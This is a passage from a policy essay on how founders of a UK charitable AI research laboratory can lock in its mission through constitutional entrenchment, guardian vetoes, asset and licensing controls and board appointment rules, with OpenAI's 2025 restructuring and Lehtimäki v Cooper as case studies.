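Some sceptics would rely instead on regulation, which can bind every laboratory at once. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two AI companies would achieve little, because competitors would rush to take up any profitable project a guardian stopped. The same is true of a cautious non-profit. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves.

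But Fried and Reiter also think governments have a limited ability to regulate a technology that changes this quickly. Even good regulation would leave much of the problem unsolved. A law that stopped a laboratory from releasing a dangerous model would still let it abandon safety research to build a harmless, profitable shopping assistant.

Public ownership would give the laboratory the living owner that Hobhouse wanted. The government could change the research as the technology changed, and would not need to make a profit. But a new minister could also replace the laboratory's leaders to change the research for worse reasons, such as faster economic growth or better weapons. Turgot and Mill trusted the state to redirect old endowments sensibly, and a founder who shares their confidence has much less need for a mission lock.

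Removable guardians are the easiest of these alternatives to combine with a charity. A non-profit has no investors who could remove a guardian, and its largest funder would be a poor substitute because the guardian may need to protect the laboratory from that funder. A panel of outside institutions could hold the removal power instead, since Fried and Reiter's point about deterrence does not depend on the holder having money at stake. The panel should not also choose the new guardian, because it could then keep dismissing guardians until it found one that agreed with it.

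## How hard can the constitution be made to change?

No British legal form lets founders write a clause that nobody can change. ARIA seems to have known this, since it asked applicants to make the important features immutable only "as far as possible". Founders can still decide how many people must agree to a change and whether one of them has to be an outsider.

The clauses most worth protecting are the objects, the non-profit clause, which forbids paying profits to members, and the winding-up clause, which determines who receives the assets if the organisation closes. For example, the Ecclesiastical Law Society's *Constitution* (2023), which governs a CIO, forbids payments to members "by way of dividend, bonus or otherwise by way of profit", but allows reasonable pay for goods and services to a member who is not a trustee. The same wording would let a cloud computing company be a member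 of an AI laboratory and sell it computing power.

### The rules for each legal form

A company changes its articles by special resolution, which needs at least 75% of the votes. The *Companies Act 2006* does not require an ordinary company to ask anyone else for approval. Under the Act, as reproduced by Better Regulation, a company's objects are unlimited unless its articles restrict them, so its members could even delete the objects clause and leave the company free to do anything lawful.

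A charitable company in England and Wales needs the same vote, but it must also get the Charity Commission's written consent before making a "regulated alteration" under the *Charities Act 2011*. This means a change to its charitable purposes or winding-up clause, or one that would allow benefits to directors, members or people connected with them. Connected people include close relatives, business partners and companies in which a director has a substantial interest, so a change allowing payments to a start-up that a director largely owned would need consent.

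A CIO needs consent for the same changes. Its members can amend the constitution only with 75% of the votes cast at a general meeting, or by unanimous agreement without a meeting. Under the *Charities Act 2011*, they cannot use this power to stop the CIO from being a charity.

Trusts and unincorporated associations have had a new statutory power to amend their governing documents since 7 March 2024, when part of the Charities Act 2022 came into force. The power is set out in the part of the 2011 Act headed *Powers to amend trusts and use capital*. Trustees can usually rely on a power in their own governing document instead, according to the law firm Willans' *Updating charity constitutions*. If they use the statutory power, they need the Commission's consent for some extra changes, including lifting a restriction on permanent endowment (capital that a charity must normally keep) and overriding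 the rights of a named outsider who objects.

The table covers England and Wales where charities are concerned, since Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own legislation.

| Form | Votes needed | Outside consent | Can it leave charity or CIC status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company limited by guarantee | 75% of members' votes | None, unless the articles require it | It has neither status, and its members can delete the non-profit clause |
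| Charitable company | 75% of members' votes | Charity Commission, for purposes, the winding-up clause and new benefits to directors or members | Possible in principle, but earlier donations and income stay charitable. It can become a CIC with the Commission's consent |
| CIO | 75% of votes cast at a meeting, or all members without one | As for a charitable company | Not by amending its constitution |
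| Charitable trust | 75% of trustees | As for a charitable company, and also for permanent endowment and outsiders' rights | Not under the statutory power |
| Unincorporated association that is a charity | A majority of trustees, and 75% of members who vote at a meeting | As for a charitable trust | Not under the statutory power |
| CIC | 75% of members' votes | CIC Regulator, for the objects. Members cannot remove the asset lock | Only to become a charity or an asset-locked community benefit society |
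| Community benefit society | Whatever majority its own rules set | The FCA must register the change | It has neither status unless it is also a charity. Members cannot remove a statutory asset lock |

If a charitable company holding £5m of donations stopped being a charity, it would still have to spend that money on its old purposes. The same rule covers income it has already earned and property that represents a gift, which might include a model trained with donated money. A model the company trained later with investors' money would probably fall outside the rule.

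### What the Charity Commission must weigh

The Commission must consider three matters before it consents to new purposes, and the test is the same for charitable companies, CIOs, trusts and associations. The *Charities Act 2011* tells it to have regard to:

- the purposes the charity had when it was established, if the Commission can reasonably find them out
- the desirability of keeping the new purposes similar to those they replace, so far as is reasonably practicable
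- the need for purposes that are suitable and effective in current social and economic circumstances.

A laboratory whose object was to develop AI that people can safely rely on might no longer be able to afford to train its own models. If it asked to test other organisations' models instead, the Commission would probably agree, because the new purpose is close to the old one and suits the circumstances better. If it asked to advance education in computing, the Commission would have a good reason to refuse, since that object is much broader. But it would not have to refuse, because "have regard to" requires the Commission to consider each matter without making any of them decisive.

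The test gives some protection against gradual drift, because the Commission has to look back at the founding purposes each time a board asks to change them. It should notice if, for example, a board asks for three modest changes over nine years, each quite similar to the purposes it replaces, that together would take the organisation a long way from where it started.

However, the list does not include who would gain from the change or what a guardian or major funder thinks of it. The Commission can presumably consider these, but a founder who wants an outsider to have a definite say has to write that into the constitution.

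Trustees may also be able to reword the objects of a charitable company without the Commission's consent, because they need it only if the amendment alters the charitable purposes. A board that cut "safely" from "AI that people can safely rely on" might claim that it had changed only the wording. The Commission might well disagree, but someone would first have to tell it about the change.

### What entrenchment can and cannot do

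An entrenched provision is a clause that members can change only on stricter conditions than the usual 75% vote. The articles might require a 90% vote or, in an example from the law firm Myerson's *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, an outsider's written consent. CIOs can also entrench provisions under the *Charitable Incorporated Organisations (General) Regulations 2012*.

A CIO can entrench a provision only in the constitution its founders send with their application, or later if every member agrees. Parliament passed the same rule for companies in the Companies Act 2006, but ministers did not bring it into force with the rest of its section in October 2009 (*Amendments to the Companies Act 2006 (Commencement No. 8) Order 2008*). The private equity trade body BVCA (2012) warned that introducing the rule would lead to expensive litigation. The official text of the Act still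 showed the section as only partly in force in August 2025, so a company can apparently entrench a clause by special resolution.

This helps founders who forgot to include a lock, but a board with 75% of the votes could also use it to entrench its own right to choose its successors.

Entrenchment never makes a clause permanent. The members of a company or CIO can change an entrenched provision if they all agree, whatever the constitution says. A court with the power to do so can also order a change. The Charity Commission can alter a CIO's constitution by order, and it can sometimes make a scheme, a legal document that replaces a charity's purposes or rules.

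Parliament can change the law that makes the lock work, as it did for trusts in 2022. A trust deed written in 1990 could have required a particular university's consent to any amendment. Since March 2024, 75% of the trustees have been able to override the university if the Commission agrees. The law firm Wrigleys notes that the new power applies whatever express power the governing document contains. According to Birketts' *Third phase of changes to charity law come into force*, more than two thirds of registered charities are unincorporated, so the reform reached most existing charities.

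### A laboratory with ten members

Giving an outside guardian a vote may not let it block changes to the constitution. If a charitable company's members are its nine trustees and a guardian charity, with one vote each, a special resolution needs eight votes when all ten vote. The trustees can therefore outvote the guardian even if one of them sides with it.

The Commission would still have to consent to new purposes, a new winding-up clause or new benefits for the trustees. Removing the guardian is not a regulated alteration, so it would not need consent. The trustees could therefore delete the guardian's rights first and then ask the Commission to approve new purposes, when nobody inside the company would be left to object.

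The founders could instead give the guardian more votes. It would need four to block the nine trustees, because with three the trustees would still have exactly 75% of the votes. But if the trustees then admitted three friends as members, the trustees and their friends would together have twelve votes out of sixteen, which is 75% again.

A better solution is for the articles to require the guardian's written consent to any change to the objects, the non-profit clause, the winding-up clause or the guardian's own rights. Even nine-tenths of the members could not then change these provisions without that consent, and adding new members would not remove the requirement.

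### Ways round the lock

If the constitution requires the guardian's consent only for changes to the objects, the trustees could try to repeal that requirement and then change the objects by special resolution alone. To prevent this, the clause on the guardian's rights has to list the consent requirement itself as one of those rights.

The trustees might instead end the guardian's membership, perhaps under an article that lets the board expel members. The nine trustees would then be the only members and could change any entrenched provision by agreeing among themselves. So the guardian's rights must include a membership that nobody can end without the guardian's consent.

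For the same reason, the guardian has to be a member. If it had a veto but wasn't a member, the nine trustees could override it whenever they were unanimous. An outsider's veto is a little safer in a trust or association, where the Commission would have to agree to the override.

Trustees who wanted to change the protected clauses could wait for the guardian charity to close or resign. The articles could freeze those clauses until a new guardian arrived, but the remaining members could lift the freeze if they all agreed. The founders should therefore make two guardians members from the start, so that the second can take over the veto if the first closes or resigns. They should also set out in the articles who would replace either guardian. Network Rail (2019), the company that runs most of Britain's railway, has a "Special Member" who appoints one of its directors. Its articles define this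 member as the Secretary of State or a successor named under later legislation, so the role can continue if that office is abolished.

A vote to pay dividends to the members would conflict with the non-profit clause, and the trustees would need the Commission's consent as well as the guardian's.

The trustees could also vote to close the company. The lock might not stop them, but the winding-up clause would determine where the assets went. The clause should name a recipient or let the guardian approve one. If it required only "a charity with similar purposes", the trustees could set up a new charity without a guardian and transfer all the assets to it.

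A conversion is harder to prevent. The trustees might try to convert the company into a CIO or a CIC whose constitution leaves out the guardian. None of the four protected parts clearly covers this, so the guardian's rights should include consent to any conversion or merger. That may not be enough, because legislation sets the procedure for conversions and a court might decide that the articles cannot add to it. The guardian would then have to persuade the Commission to object.

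Finally, the trustees could ignore the lock. When a company with an entrenched provision amends its articles, it certifies that it followed the rules, for example on Companies House's *Statement of compliance where amendment of articles restricted* (2026). Companies House may rely on the certificate and does not have to check whether the guardian signed. A false certificate could leave an invalid amendment on the public register until the guardian took the company to court.

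Members can pass a special resolution in writing without a meeting, so the guardian might not have a chance to argue against it. The BVCA pointed out that a written resolution can succeed without a particular member's vote. The articles should require the company to send the guardian every proposed resolution several weeks in advance.

All these clauses protect the text of the constitution. They do not stop the trustees from transferring the laboratory's models and staff to another organisation, or from choosing successors who care less about the mission.

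### When a court can direct a member's vote

A charity's guardian cannot use its veto however it likes. The UK Supreme Court case *Lehtimäki v Cooper* (2020) concerned the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a charitable company that helps children in developing countries and has more than $4bn in assets. Sir Christopher Hohn and Jamie Cooper founded it while they were married. When the marriage broke down, they agreed that Cooper would leave the foundation and it would give $360m to a new charity she had founded.

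Because the grant was connected with a director's departure, company law required the members to approve it. There were only three members, and both founders had a conflict of interest. That left the decision to Marko Lehtimäki, who would not say how he intended to vote.

The trustees asked the High Court to make the decision for them. The judge found that the grant was in the charity's best interests, although he accepted that a reasonable person could disagree. He approved it and ordered Lehtimäki to vote for it. The Court of Appeal cancelled the order because Lehtimäki had said he would do what he thought best for the charity's purposes. The Supreme Court restored the order in July 2020.

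Lady Arden, who gave the only judgment on a member's duties, held that a member of a charitable company is a fiduciary, someone who owes single-minded loyalty in the matters the duty covers, in this case to the charity's purposes. The judges disagreed about why a court could tell such a member how to vote. Lord Briggs and two others held that the High Court had settled what was best for the charity, so any member who voted the other way would breach their duty. Lady Arden thought that a member who honestly disagreed would not be in breach. She would let courts intervene only in rare cases, and considered this one of them because the founders' feud threatened the charity's existence.

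In the ten-member laboratory, this duty would apply to the trustees when they vote as members. If eight of them voted to weaken the objects because an AI company had promised them jobs, they would be in breach. The breach would be difficult to prove, though. Under the Court of Appeal's judgment, quoted in *Lehtimaki v The Children's Investment Fund Foundation (UK) and Others*, members must vote in the way they honestly believe would further the charity's purposes, and the eight trustees would no doubt claim that they had.

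The guardian could not refuse consent to an amendment in order to protect a rival project that it funded. Even if it refused in good faith, the trustees could ask a court whether the amendment was in the laboratory's best interests. On Lord Briggs's reasoning, the guardian would have to consent if the court approved the amendment. The Commission's consent would not bind the guardian in this way, because the Commission would only be permitting the amendment, not deciding that the laboratory should make it.

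The ruling's scope is uncertain. Mills (2020) notes in *Where duty lies* that the court found a duty for votes on payments for loss of office and left other situations to later cases. *Supreme Court case report 1*, by the law firm Wilsons, answers "yes and no" to whether charity members should now count as fiduciaries. Maitland Chambers, which had a barrister in the case, stresses in *Cooper v Lehtïmaki* (2020) that the power to direct a vote is exceptional.

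A court might be more reluctant to overrule a guardian than to overrule Lehtimäki. He had the deciding vote by accident, whereas the laboratory's founders would have given the guardian its veto deliberately. Lady Arden also accepted that a charity's constitution shapes its members' duties. The articles should therefore state that the guardian may refuse any change it believes would weaken the mission, even if the trustees have sensible reasons for wanting it.

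CIO members have a similar duty under the Charities Act. According to Penningtons' *Supreme Court rules on the fiduciary duties of members of charitable companies*, the ruling arguably applies to charitable community benefit societies too. In ordinary companies, members can generally vote in their own interests, although the law firm Boyes Turner mentions an exception for votes to amend the articles. A guardian might therefore have more freedom in how it votes in a company that is not a charity, but it might also be freer to sell its consent, which is another reason to choose a guardian that is itself a charity.

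### The cost of locking too much

WTLR's *Lehtimäki & ors v Cooper* (2020) records that the founders of the Children's Investment Fund Foundation made their agreement in July 2015. The Supreme Court ruled five years later. A charity with $4bn could survive that wait, but a laboratory relying on ARIA's two-year grant would have run out of money long before the judgment.

The more people who must consent to a change, the more likely deadlock becomes. If the constitution required all ten members to agree to any change in the objects, one member who had fallen out with the others, or had stopped answering emails, could keep the laboratory committed to work that no longer made sense.

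Entrenching the whole constitution would also be a mistake. If the guardian had to approve changes to the notice period for meetings and the rules on electronic signatures, it would regularly receive routine requests, and after a few years it might sign them without reading them. It is much more likely to read a request carefully if it receives one every three years.

Before March 2024, the trustees of an unincorporated charity generally had to meet the cy-près conditions before they could change its purposes. *Charities Act 2022 part one*, a presentation by the law firm Shoosmiths, calls this requirement potentially inflexible. Parliament decided that the old law was too restrictive and introduced an easier test, under which trustees no longer need to prove that the existing purposes have failed.

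A laboratory can make its lock less burdensome by setting the guardian a deadline. It could give the guardian sixty days to answer and require written reasons for a refusal. Those reasons would also help a court decide whether the guardian had acted properly. If the guardian did not reply, the decision should pass to the second guardian. Silence should not count as consent, because that would give the trustees a reason to send their most controversial amendment when the guardian was likely to be on holiday.

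## Does keeping the assets keep the research on mission?

A charity can sell its laboratory without breaching even a well-drafted constitution. A guardian's power to veto amendments doesn't prevent this, because a sale doesn't amend the constitution. If the buyer pays full price, the charity is no poorer, but the buyer now owns the research, including the models and patents.

Suppose an AI company offers a charity £60m for its models, code and patents, and offers jobs to the charity's forty researchers. An independent valuer thinks the assets are worth £50m, so the trustees could easily defend the price. ARIA planned to spend about £9m a year on its laboratory, so £60m would pay for research on that scale for more than six years, if the charity could find another team. The company could turn the first team's work into whatever product it liked.

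A lock on value stops an organisation's wealth from passing to private owners, while a lock on activity keeps the organisation doing its own research under people accountable for the mission. Most of the legal devices available in the UK lock value. For example, the asset lock of a community interest company allows the company to sell any asset at market price.

Selling is sometimes the right decision. The laboratory's methods might be out of date, or universities might do better work with the £60m. So founders should want an outsider to examine a sale, but they would be unwise to forbid it.

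### What English law protects

Section 197 of the *Charities Act 2011* keeps a company's earlier gifts and income charitable, but only if the company changes its constitution in a way that ends its charitable status. It also covers later income from the protected property, so royalties on a patent that came out of donated research would stay charitable.

The section does not cover property that the company acquired for full value, but if a laboratory bought £2m of computers with donated money, the section would still protect them because they represent the gift. It probably would not protect computers bought with a £2m loan. A hospital's payment for software at the market price is not a gift, but the section would normally cover it as income if the laboratory earned it before the change.

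Section 197 would not affect the £60m sale, because the laboratory would still be a charity afterwards. If it later gave up that status, the section would protect the £60m it received for the models but would not recover the models themselves.

The trustees' ordinary duties do apply to a sale. They must act in the charity's interests, so they could not sell the models to a friend for half their value, and a prudent board would get a valuation and look for other bidders. Charity law also generally requires trustees to take professional advice on the terms before selling land, but it has no equivalent rule for patents or model weights.

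The wording of a charity's objects can help a little. A charity that exists "to advance research into safe AI" could sell its laboratory, give the proceeds to universities and stay within its objects. If it existed "to carry out" that research, it would have to rebuild a laboratory or ask the Charity Commission to approve new purposes. But that wording would also hold back a charity that had a good reason to become a grant-maker. Neither wording clearly prevents the sale.

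### How OpenAI's research left the non-profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its founders expected donations to pay for the research.

By 2018 OpenAI's board had decided that donations would never cover its costs. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter in which its lawyers defended its plans to the Californian authorities, reports that GPT-3 (2020) needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 (2018).

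In 2019 OpenAI's board created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors and give staff a financial interest. The subsidiary capped investors' and employees' profits, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board kept control, and OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

The non-profit also transferred some of its assets to the subsidiary. In return it received a capped stake that, according to OpenAI, was equal to the assets' fair market value as independently assessed. If that is right, the non-profit lost no value in the transfer, and an English asset lock would probably have allowed it. But from then on the research had investors, who later wanted different terms.

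In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the whole business and that the non-profit hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The non-profit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee.

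An English charity that tried this might have needed the Charity Commission's consent to change its purposes. But a purpose as broad as making AGI benefit humanity doesn't require a charity to keep control of a laboratory, and its trustees could have argued that paying for AI in schools and hospitals was one way to serve that purpose.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities in their states and could have sued to stop the plan. After they intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. It completed a revised restructuring, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025.

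The estimates of the non-profit's earlier stakes in this table come from press reports that Not For Private Gain collected.

| | 2015 | 2019 | December 2024 plan, later dropped | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the research | The non-profit | A capped-profit subsidiary | A public benefit corporation | A public benefit corporation |
| The non-profit's control | Complete | Complete, including management | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the board, and can block unsafe releases and some major changes |
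| The non-profit's financial interest | Everything | About 2% in 2023, plus all profits above the caps | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

### What the 2025 deal gave the non-profit

The non-profit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company it controls is OpenAI Group. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's share was worth about $130bn.

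The Foundation controls the company through separate Class N shares, not through that 26%. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. The campaigner Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board. Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only with a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

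The California Attorney General (2025) set out the main concessions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Several of them protect the research as well as the money:

- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, issue shares that carry a vote on directors.
- When directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
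- The Foundation's safety and security committee has an effective right of approval over the company's actions in this area, and can halt the release of a model. Its chair cannot be one of the company's directors.
- The company must give the Foundation the research, intellectual property, models and staff time it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

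Delaware secured very similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

The right to use the company's research is an unusual term, and a British charity could copy it. A charity that had moved its models into a subsidiary could then still study them, or test them for faults, without negotiating a price. The right would be even more useful if it survived a sale of the subsidiary.

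The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, including a change of control, a new mission for the company and the loss of the Foundation's power to appoint directors. The list does not include a sale of assets that leaves control unchanged. The memorandum also does not say that the attorney general can veto a change, so an objection might have to go to court.

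Campaigners question how well OpenAI has kept to the deal, but its terms would have a weakness even if everyone obeyed them. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except the chair of the safety committee also sat on the company's board. If the company wanted to sell a research division, almost the same people would request permission and decide whether to grant it. The deal required a second director to leave the company's board within a year, which would help only slightly. The Foundation's directors can also decide to give up the Class N shares.

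Under the old structure, the non-profit alone was supposed to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The non-profit has also lost this exclusivity, which had no obvious price. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, through 2032. A licence has therefore given Microsoft access to the technology that OpenAI had most clearly reserved for the non-profit, without the sale of a laboratory.

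### Did the non-profit get a fair price?

In its defence, OpenAI argues that the old structure would have left too little money for the mission. Its May 2025 letter said that many potential investors had declined because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and that others had made their investment conditional on a new structure. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI first. It also argued that its charitable assets were mainly its stakes in the subsidiary, and that it had never diverted these to private use.

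The letter compares OpenAI with Mozilla, a non-profit whose for-profit subsidiary develops the Firefox browser. The comparison helps show that a charity can own a business. But Mozilla's subsidiary has no outside investors, so Mozilla never had to decide how much of the company investors should own or how much power the non-profit should give up to satisfy them.

The critics' main complaint is the removal of the profit caps. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a journalist's account of the deal in Obsolete, argues that the old structure would have been worth far more to the public if OpenAI succeeded on the scale it hoped for. The article uses assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek to model a case in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. With the caps in place, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of this and the non-profit most of the rest. Without them, the non-profit's 26%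 stake would be worth about $8 trillion.

That loss would be enormous, but it would occur only in an extreme case. The Foundation's $130bn stake implied that the whole company was worth about $500bn. At that value, the 2% stake reported in 2023 would have been worth about $10bn, plus the value of the right to profits above the caps. So the non-profit probably gained from the exchange if OpenAI only becomes one of the world's largest companies, but lost if it transforms the world economy.

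The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. This restores some of what it lost in the extreme case, but OpenAI has not published enough about the warrant or the old caps for outsiders to work out how much.

Obsolete also argues that investors wanted to remove the caps, which would matter only if OpenAI did spectacularly well, because they now saw a real chance of reaching them. The finance professor Luigi Zingales similarly argued that a cap of 100 times the money invested did little to limit OpenAI's fundraising. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI says it lost investors over the structure, but investors may refuse terms because they expect to get better ones.

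Buyers usually pay extra for enough shares to control a company. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this premium alone entitled the non-profit to between 20% and 40% of OpenAI, which would have been $100bn to $200bn at the October valuation. He is right that control is worth money, but the Foundation sold only part of it and can still appoint directors, so it would be odd to pay it the full price.

Most of this dispute is about value. If the Foundation had received 60% instead of 26%, it would have had much more to spend on charity, but the same directors could still have put the company's growth ahead of its mission. Obsolete suggests that a fully independent non-profit with $150bn might have served the mission better by lobbying for binding safeguards on AI. An English charity could not have that as its purpose, because the purpose is political, but it could fund research into safeguards. Obsolete's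 suggestion is the best argument for taking the money, but it depends on the non-profit becoming completely independent of the company.

### When the assets pull the wrong way

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2bn of shares in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8bn, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. It had begun the year with about $14m. It made about $41m in grants that year, although it had held the new stake for only two months.

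In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs the board, announced that the Foundation would spend an initial $25bn on curing diseases and on technical ways to make society more resilient to AI. He pointed out that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation will have to give away. That money could pay for a lot of useful work.

It also gives the Foundation a reason to avoid harming the company. If its safety committee halted a model and the shares fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14bn, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. Not For Private Gain adds that the warrant could make the committee favour speed, because the company has only fifteen years to reach its target. The group also worries that the Foundation might avoid funding research that exposes faults in OpenAI's models.

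A charity with a valuable subsidiary could reduce this conflict by selling its right to profits over several years and keeping its votes. The Foundation's Class N shares would apparently let it do this. Its income would then come from ordinary investments, so halting a model would cost it much less. Investors might resist being controlled by an owner with no financial stake, and would probably pay less for their shares, but a guardian is supposed to have little or no financial stake.

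### Keep ownership in the charity

A founder who wants to protect models, code and patents can start by making sure the charity owns them. The charity can then license each one to a trading subsidiary for a particular use. If investors buy the subsidiary, they get a business with a licence, and the charity still owns the assets.

Ownership of new research partly depends on who employs the researchers. In the UK, the employer normally owns what its staff invent or write in the course of their jobs. If the trading subsidiary employs the researchers, it will own their new work unless a contract transfers it to the charity. Contractors, students and visiting academics may own what they contribute, so the charity should get a written assignment of rights before they start.

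The constitution should then require the guardian's consent for any sale of the laboratory's main assets, and should treat all sales within, say, three years as a single sale. Otherwise the trustees could sell a model in January, the tools for training it in June and the patents in November, and claim that none was important enough to need consent. The same rule should cover using the assets as security for loans, since a lender that takes the patents after a default can sell them to anyone.

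Before it agrees to a sale, the guardian should ask what the charity will do with the proceeds. It should be more willing to agree if the charity has a specific plan, such as funding a better team at a university, than if the charity intends to decide later.

The charity could protect access to some of its work by giving up exclusive control. If it released a testing tool under an irrevocable open licence, anyone could keep using that version after a sale. This would not work for a dangerous model, because publishing it would cause the harm the charity was trying to prevent.

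### Licences that amount to a sale

An exclusive licence can transfer almost everything that matters about a model while the charity remains its legal owner. The constitution should therefore require the guardian's consent for any exclusive licence, even if the price is fair.

"Exclusive" needs a careful definition. A company might accept a non-exclusive licence if the charity also promised not to deal with its four main competitors, or to wait three years before licensing anyone else. It might ask for exclusive rights only in health care, which could be the only field where the model was useful. The guardian should have to approve any of these arrangements, and any licence that lasts beyond a fixed period. Five years would be long in AI, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology runs for about seven years from the 2025 deal.

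Model weights need a stricter rule than patents. When a patent licence ends, the former licensee has to stop using the invention or risk a lawsuit, but a company that licensed weights may still have a copy, and the charity may never find out. The charity could avoid this by keeping the model on computers it controls and letting customers send it questions. If a customer insists on having the weights, the guardian should treat the request as seriously as a proposed sale.

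### Stop subsidiaries from issuing shares

A charity can also lose control of a laboratory without selling or licensing anything. If it owns all 100 shares in its research subsidiary and the subsidiary issues 150 new ones to investors, the charity's holding falls to 40%. It could still block changes to the subsidiary's articles, which need 75% of the votes, but the investors could choose the directors.

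The subsidiary's articles should forbid new shares without the guardian's consent, and the guardian should hold one share in the subsidiary, with no right to profits. Without that share, the charity would be the only member, and its trustees could remove the clause on their own, because members can change an entrenched provision if they all agree.

The clause should cover share options and loans that convert into shares, because both can dilute the charity's shareholding later. It should also cover the laboratory's creation of subsidiaries, because a laboratory that cannot issue shares might otherwise move its best project into a new company that can.

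Founders who expect to sell some shares could copy OpenAI and put the power to appoint directors in a separate class of shares that only the charity can hold. But they should decide in advance what happens if the company floats, since public investors and their advisers may press for changes. Anthropic rewrote its share structure before its flotation. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's chief executive has ruled out a flotation in 2026 (*OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, 2026). Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a flotation.

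### Getting the research back

A reversion clause returns an asset to the charity if the new owner breaks a condition. For example, a charity that sells its patents to a medical company might require their return if the company stops developing safe diagnostic tools, sells itself to a competitor or breaks an agreed safety standard.

The conditions have to be specific enough for a court to apply. A condition such as "if the buyer releases the model without an independent safety test" gives the charity something it can prove, whereas "if the buyer ceases to act in the interests of humanity" would lead to years of argument.

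A clause that returns assets to the charity when the buyer becomes insolvent is unreliable, because English courts may refuse to enforce a term that takes property away from creditors on insolvency. The charity would be safer if it kept ownership and granted a licence, or if the clause took effect at an earlier warning sign, such as a missed safety report. Under either a licence or a reversion clause, a company that returns model weights may have kept a copy.

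A buyer will pay less for assets that it might have to give back. If an unrestricted sale would raise £60m and one with a reversion clause £35m, the trustees have to explain why they gave up £25m. They should be able to, because a charity holds its assets to advance its purposes, not simply to sell them for the highest price. Explaining it would be easier if the constitution required such clauses, because nobody could then accuse the trustees of favouring the buyer.

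### Bind the next owner too

A contract normally binds only the people who sign it. If the medical company promises never to license the patents exclusively and then sells them, the new owner may be free to license them exclusively. The original sale agreement should forbid a resale unless the next buyer signs the same promises, including the promise to impose them on any later buyer. If the company ignores this, the charity can sue it for breach of contract but may not be able to recover the patents from a buyer who didn't know about the restriction.

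Transfers to another charity need similar terms, although trustees may see less reason for them. A merger partner could have admirable objects but no guardian, and its board could later sell the laboratory. Before any transfer, the recipient should adopt the same rules on sales, licences and new shares, and give the guardian the same powers to enforce them. A large university would probably refuse to change its constitution for one laboratory, but it could put the laboratory in a separate charitable subsidiary with the guardian as a member.

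None of these clauses would stop the company from withdrawing its £60m offer and hiring most of the researchers instead. A charity that refuses a sale therefore needs to give its researchers a reason to stay, and a guardian that blocks a sale should ask how the charity will pay them.

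## Who should choose and remove the board?

A guardian or regulator sees only a few of a laboratory's decisions. The board makes the rest alone, including whether to ask for the guardian's consent, so anyone who can appoint enough board members can redirect the research without amending the constitution. ARIA left applicants to work out who should appoint the board and who should be able to dismiss it.

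Suppose a charity has nine trustees who serve three-year terms, with three retiring each year. An AI company wants to license the charity's models cheaply but has no allies on the board. This table shows how many seats the company's allies would hold after each annual round of appointments.

| What the company controls | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only body that appoints trustees | 3 | 6 | 9 |
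| One of three bodies that appoint three trustees each | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two of those three bodies | 2 | 4 | 6 |

If one body makes every appointment, the company can get a majority after the second round by winning over that body. With three appointing bodies, it has to win over two of them and wait for the third round.

The extra year depends on each body filling one seat a year. If all three of a body's seats were filled at the same time, a company that controlled two bodies could have six seats after two rounds. The bodies also need to be independent of one another. Three universities whose computer science departments all rely on the same AI company would offer little more protection than one.

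### Five ways to fill a seat

The simplest method is to let the board choose its own successors, as OpenAI's non-profit and Anthropic's trustees do. Existing trustees know which skills the board lacks, and an outsider can't pack the board directly. But a persuasive chair or chief executive can suggest one friend after another. If three trustees on a nine-member board retire and have no vote on their replacements, four of the remaining six can fill all three seats with allies. A group too small to win a vote of the full board would then hold seven of the nine seats.

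Electing trustees by a vote of the members makes them accountable to people outside the board. This suits a body with a real community, such as scientists who share testing tools. However, a company could take control of the board by paying for its employees to join. If 60 people usually vote and membership costs £20 a year, a company could sign up 61 employees for £1,220 and win every seat. Founders can make this harder by requiring a year's membership before anyone votes and by limiting the number of voters from one employer. The board should not have full discretion over who becomes a member, because it could then admit only its own supporters.

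Outside institutions can also nominate trustees, as the Francis Crick Institute's six shareholders do. A university or learned society has a reputation to protect and will probably outlast the founders. But it also has its own interests, and a company that funds a new university building may gain some influence over whom the university nominates. A more common risk is that the institution cares little about the laboratory and nominates whoever is available.

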